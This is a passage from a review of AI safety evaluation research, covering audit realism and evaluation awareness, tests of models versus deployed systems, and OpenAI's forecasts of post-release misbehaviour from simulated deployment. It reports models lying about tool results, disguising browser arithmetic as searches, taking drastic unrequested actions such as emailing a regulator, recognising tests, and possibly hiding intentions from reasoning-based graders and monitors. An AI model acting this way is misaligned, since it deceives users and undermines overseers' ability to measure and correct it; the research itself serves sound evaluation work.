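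The fall for GPT-5.5 has a similar explanation. In the original audits, much of its concerning behaviour was drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing when it couldn't reach anyone responsible. In the more realistic scenarios, it could reach someone and raised the problem with them instead. The more realistic audits also strayed further from the scenarios the researchers had specified, especially for GPT-5.5. An experiment to isolate the effect of evaluation awareness would have to change only the clues that the scenario is a test.

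Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested coding agents inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code. This raised the realism measure from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but by no more than three percentage points for the other four models, and it didn't reduce how often the models voiced suspicion. Combining the software with the revised messages gave the highest realism for every model.

The scenarios in those coding tests were mostly dramatic, such as a chance for the model to copy itself elsewhere, and a model might recognise them as tests for that reason alone. The researchers therefore also began audits with the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, even the better of the two methods, used alone, scored below 20% on the realism measure, because the simulated environment itself still revealed that they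 were audits.

The right method depends on what the tester wants to know. When the researchers used a similar amount of computing on longer audits that could go back and try other approaches, the worst transcripts contained more concerning behaviour but were less realistic. Such audits are good for discovering what a model can do wrong, but poor for estimating how often it will do so in use, where nobody is searching for its worst response. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI has done for its release forecasts, comes closer to measuring that frequency.

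### Testing the model or the deployed system

Some researchers conclude that tests of a model alone can never establish that a deployed system is safe. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $M$ is the model, $S$ is the scaffold and $C$ is the context, including the users, the task and any human oversight. Two clinics might use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes it ask about allergies and current medication before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone would give both clinics the same score, although their patients face different risks.

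The study also tested whether a scaffold has the same effect on every model. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each worked with four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Human graders scored how well the responses helped users check the answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. Instructions designed to encourage such help raised Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 with every set. There were only about 15 transcripts for each combination, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Testers therefore can't measure a scaffold's effect on one model and add it to another model's score.

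One objection is that companies already evaluate their deployed systems directly. They monitor usage, compare versions on live users and track whether people complete their tasks. If these measurements cover the real model, scaffold and users, it may not matter that earlier tests left some of them out.

Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that these figures measure whether a system meets the company's goals, which may differ from users' interests. A person who gets confident but wrong medical advice may leave satisfied, and the company will record a completed task. The researchers would rather standardise direct evaluation and add measures of what users need, such as whether they can check an answer, which none of the 16 benchmarks in the review measured.

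The reply is convincing about ordinary usage data, which usually aren't labelled for harm. It is less convincing if a company has qualified people check a random sample of real conversations for harm. If they found no harmful responses in 3,000 conversations, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate in use was below about 0.1%, without assuming that tests resemble use. The checkers would still need to recognise harm that depends on facts the user never mentioned. The result would also apply only to the current system and its current users, and the company could get it only after exposing people to the risk.

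Tests before release are therefore still necessary. The formula shows that behaviour can depend on the scaffold and context, but not how much, so it doesn't show that these tests are uninformative. In Gringras's experiment, two of the three scaffolds barely changed the average score, although they had larger effects on particular models and kinds of question. Tests of the model alone can also reveal a dangerous capability, since a harmful response that testers can reproduce proves that the model can give it. To claim that a system is safe, a developer has to test the model with the scaffold it will use, and repeat the test when either changes.

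## Forecasts of deployed AI behaviour checked after release

A developer can also test a new model on conversations that real users had with the previous one. This gives a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave, which the developer can check after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report such forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The method works as follows:

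1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to and including each message, and delete what came after.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of known categories.
4. Have an AI grader check each reply for every category. The share it flags is the forecast.
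5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

Let $h$ be a conversation up to the user's message. The forecast and the actual rate are

$$\sum_h p_{\text{old}}(h)\,P_{\text{sim}}(\text{flagged}\mid h) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_h p_{\text{new}}(h)\,P_{\text{real}}(\text{flagged}\mid h).$$

The forecast matches the behaviour observed after release if people have the same kinds of conversation with the new model as with the old one, and if the new model replies to each in testing as it would in real use. Importance weights could in principle correct for a change in the mix of conversations, but nobody knows the new mix before release.

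The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing tool results. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader. The forecasts cover the last three of the four releases, which gives 60 comparisons of predicted and actual rates.

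### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other covers nine kinds of harmful content and uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

In those nine categories, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large. When smaller changes in the nine categories were included, the gap narrowed, with the simulation correct on 20 of 27 changes and the challenging prompts on 16.

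The gap between 92% and 54% depends partly on how the researchers counted ties. None of the models gave an unsafe response to the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change in any of the three releases, and the researchers counted all three predictions as wrong. This is reasonable, because a test that can't detect a change isn't useful for forecasting one. But without extremism, the scores are 9 and 7 out of 10, and the remaining difference comes from two forecasts about violent wrongdoing.

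It is harder to predict the rate itself. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
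| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low, and Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. But the simulation also predicted almost exactly the threefold rise in lying about tools, a change that the previous model's rate could not have shown.

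Across all 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation comes from the large differences between categories. Fabricated facts, for example, are far more common than extremism in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the study's category figures give a correlation with actual rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's unadjusted rates. The median error was about 1.5-fold for both.

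The simulation therefore had no clear advantage over assuming no change. The researchers tested this with a score that measures how surprising the real count is under each forecast:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where $p$ is the forecast and the grader flagged $K$ of $N$ real replies. Lower scores are better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would do better).

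Common kinds of misbehaviour dominate this average, because the same proportional error has a larger effect when $p$ is larger. The simulation's gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. Because only a few categories determine the result, the test is weak evidence for or against the method.

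OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues that the categories that change a lot matter most. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. However, this division favours the simulation in the first group, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold there. The developer also doesn't know before release which categories will be in each group.

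### When the researchers fixed their predictions

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their predictions publicly on 6 March 2026. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates from 12 to 26 March.

The revised predictions were therefore blind to the outcomes, but not made entirely before release. The blinding prevented the researchers from adjusting the method until it matched the results. But a developer deciding in early March whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the original predictions.

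After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the comparison forecasts. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and had miscalculated the forecasts from the challenging prompts. They give the results at each stage. The table shows how many categories the simulation won and the p-value for its average score.

| Predictions | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
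|---|---|---|
| Original, 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised, 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Revised, with mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The researchers deserve credit for reporting both corrections, since both made the simulation look worse. They also say the final p-value of 0.047 doesn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

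OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, gives one of the original predictions, a harassment rate of about 47 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 63.4, which was closer to this prediction than to the revised forecast of 36.5.

The card also concluded that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely. The actual rates of lying about tools and calculator hacking both roughly tripled, and extremism rose more than fivefold, though only to 4.6 per 100,000. Unlike the numerical forecasts, this conclusion can't be checked, because the card didn't define a very significant increase.

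### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations changed or because the simulated environment differed from the real one. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own release. Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to old GPT-5.2 conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ the rate when it replies to its own, and $r(5.4)$ the actual rate. Then

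$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the total forecast error. The quantities in the first ratio on the right differ only in the conversations, and those in the second differ only in the environment. The two ratios can partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low.

Imperfect simulation of the environment caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had been perfect, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The imperfect simulation must therefore have lowered the calculator hacking forecast by a factor of at least eight.

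Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between how their simulation software and ChatGPT generated replies, which they have since fixed. Tools are another likely cause, because a simulated web search can return different results from a real one, and calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser. Such differences violate conditional exchangeability, since the same conversation leads to different behaviour in the simulation and in use. Simulating more conversations would not correct this, because it would only make the estimate of the simulated rate more precise.

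OpenAI considers this good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. That seems right for these releases. But GPT-5.4 came out only about three months after GPT-5.2 and people used it in the same product, so their conversations had little time to change. The effect of changing conversations was small here, but it may not be small after a major new feature.

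Rates also vary within a single release. The typical category's rate varied more from week to week under the same model than it changed from one model to the next, but the most variable categories changed more between models. OpenAI sometimes changed a model's standing instructions during a release, which may explain part of the weekly variation. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations in future. Their check of GPT-5.4 covered two weeks, so a forecast that was right for those weeks could be wrong a month later.

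### Whether the model can recognise the simulation

The simulation avoids evaluation awareness only if the model can't tell it from real use. The researchers used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 could tell the difference. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and they used AI monitors to search the original model's written reasoning for mentions of an alignment test and for thoughts about how it was being overseen.

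| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test by a separate copy | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% (two groups of alignment tests) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The simulation was much closer to real use than any of the traditional tests, which the copy identified largely from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The measurements show that the model suspects a test about as rarely in the simulation as in real use. This is narrower than the claim in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* that the model doesn't realise it is being tested. It is still enough for forecasting, because a model that wrongly suspects 5% of its real users of testing it should do the same in an accurate simulation.

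The model mentioned an alignment test even less often in the simulation than in real use. According to a reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, this is because tool errors and other unexpected events, which make models suspicious, were less common in the basic simulation.

However, these measurements used GPT-5.2's replies to its own earlier conversations, so they don't test whether a new model would detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. This could happen in a real forecast, where an older model wrote those replies.

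### Coding agents

Tools are a bigger problem for coding agents, which may run hundreds of commands in one task. Letting an unreleased model run these on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. In the study, another model, GPT-5.4, therefore invented the result of each command.

Researchers tested how realistic simulated endings were, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A separate copy of GPT-5.4 saw a real ending and a simulated one for the same session and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, GPT-5.4 wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

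This is a large improvement, but the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the simulator to fool this judge, while also improving the judge. A different judge might still detect differences. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions, which is a stronger result.

The researchers also used the method to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, almost always in minor ways. The study doesn't compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so it has tested how realistic these simulations are but not whether their predictions are accurate.

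### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Each new model replied to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

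So even conversations two or three years old contain useful information about a new model. Some of this must again come from the differences between common and rare categories, but the 63.9% comes from comparisons within categories and is better than chance. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use.

In a related analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within about 11-fold of the actual rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most related to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the others. A few rates close to zero may inflate that figure, since another calculation put the average error for all kinds of misalignment at 3.6-fold. Poor forecasts are to be expected in these categories, however, because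 two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and few involved the long tasks that agents perform.

Outside researchers also can't see the models' private reasoning, which the graders use to detect deception. Without it, the average error for misalignment in the main study rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Forecasts for narrower groups

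The ChatGPT forecasts exclude business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, the API through which other companies build products, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. They also exclude users who don't allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. When a hospital uses the API to summarise patient files, the users, instructions to the model and documents differ from those in the studied conversations.

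The study doesn't show how accurate the forecasts are for particular groups of users, even within ordinary ChatGPT use. It breaks down the results by type of misbehaviour and week, but not by users' age, language or country. A forecast that is right overall could still be far too low for a small group, such as teenagers.

OpenAI could check some groups with the data it already has, for example by grouping conversations by language, but misbehaviour is rare. A group with 2% of 200,000 conversations has 4,000, and at a rate of 50 per 100,000 the grader would flag about two of them. If the group's actual rate were ten times the forecast, the grader would flag about 20, enough to make the difference obvious, but a two-fold difference could easily be due to chance. A forecast for the group would need a sample drawn specifically from its conversations.

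A company that uses the API could run its own version of the method before switching to a new model. It would use the new model to replay its customers' past conversations and have people or an AI grader check the replies. This is similar to the local validation that Youssef and colleagues recommend for hospitals, and it would cover the company's own users and instructions.

### Rare failures and new capabilities

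A random sample of conversations will usually miss very rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this with weights. Red-teaming is still necessary because a very rare failure can be catastrophic.

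The researchers' claim that GPT-5.4 introduced no new kind of misalignment has similar limits. It covers only behaviour that occurs in at least about 1 in 35,000 replies, and it holds only if their automated search would find anything that occurred ten or more times in some 700,000 conversations. The main evidence for this is that the search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. The researchers acknowledge that this is a single example of a fairly common behaviour.

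A separate test of OpenAI's monitor for coding agents gives some reason for caution. OpenAI removed descriptions of known kinds of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, one at a time, to see whether it would still detect each kind. The monitor rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderately severe, but fewer than half as severe enough for OpenAI's usual human review.

When a new model can do something the old one couldn't, such as control a user's computer, the old conversations contain few requests for it. Overlap then fails, and a larger sample of old conversations won't help. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it doesn't capture how users respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments can't show whether it would help with a model that people use very differently.

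### Graders and independent checks

The same AI grader produces both the forecast and the measured rate, so the two can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a model lies about its tools in 400 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader detects half of them both before and after release. The forecast and the measured rate are both 200 per 100,000, so the forecast looks perfect. The researchers used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but many of these rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal its intentions. If future models learn to hide their intentions, the measured rates of deception could fall while the forecasts still looked accurate.

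Preparing the conversations for replay can also introduce errors. OpenAI first removes identifying details, and the GPT-5.5 card warns that this may cause false reports that a model fabricated facts, possibly more for one model than another. The card still calls the method experimental and says that some of its estimates have significant biases.

OpenAI designed the method, chose the categories, supplied the graders and reported the results. Public registration limited how much it could adjust the forecasts, and the corrections show that the researchers were willing to publish unfavourable results. But the conversations are private, so outsiders can't check the actual rates. They can make their own forecasts with WildChat, but they have to rely on OpenAI to find out whether those were right.

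This is a greater problem for models from other companies. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, the two rankings were almost identical. They acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order with a second judge, o3, but that is also an OpenAI model. They also suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect general quality instead of the serious misbehaviour that Petri is meant to find. To check the WildChat ranking against real use, the other developers would have to measure misbehaviour in their own users' conversations and publish the rates, or let an outside auditor do so.
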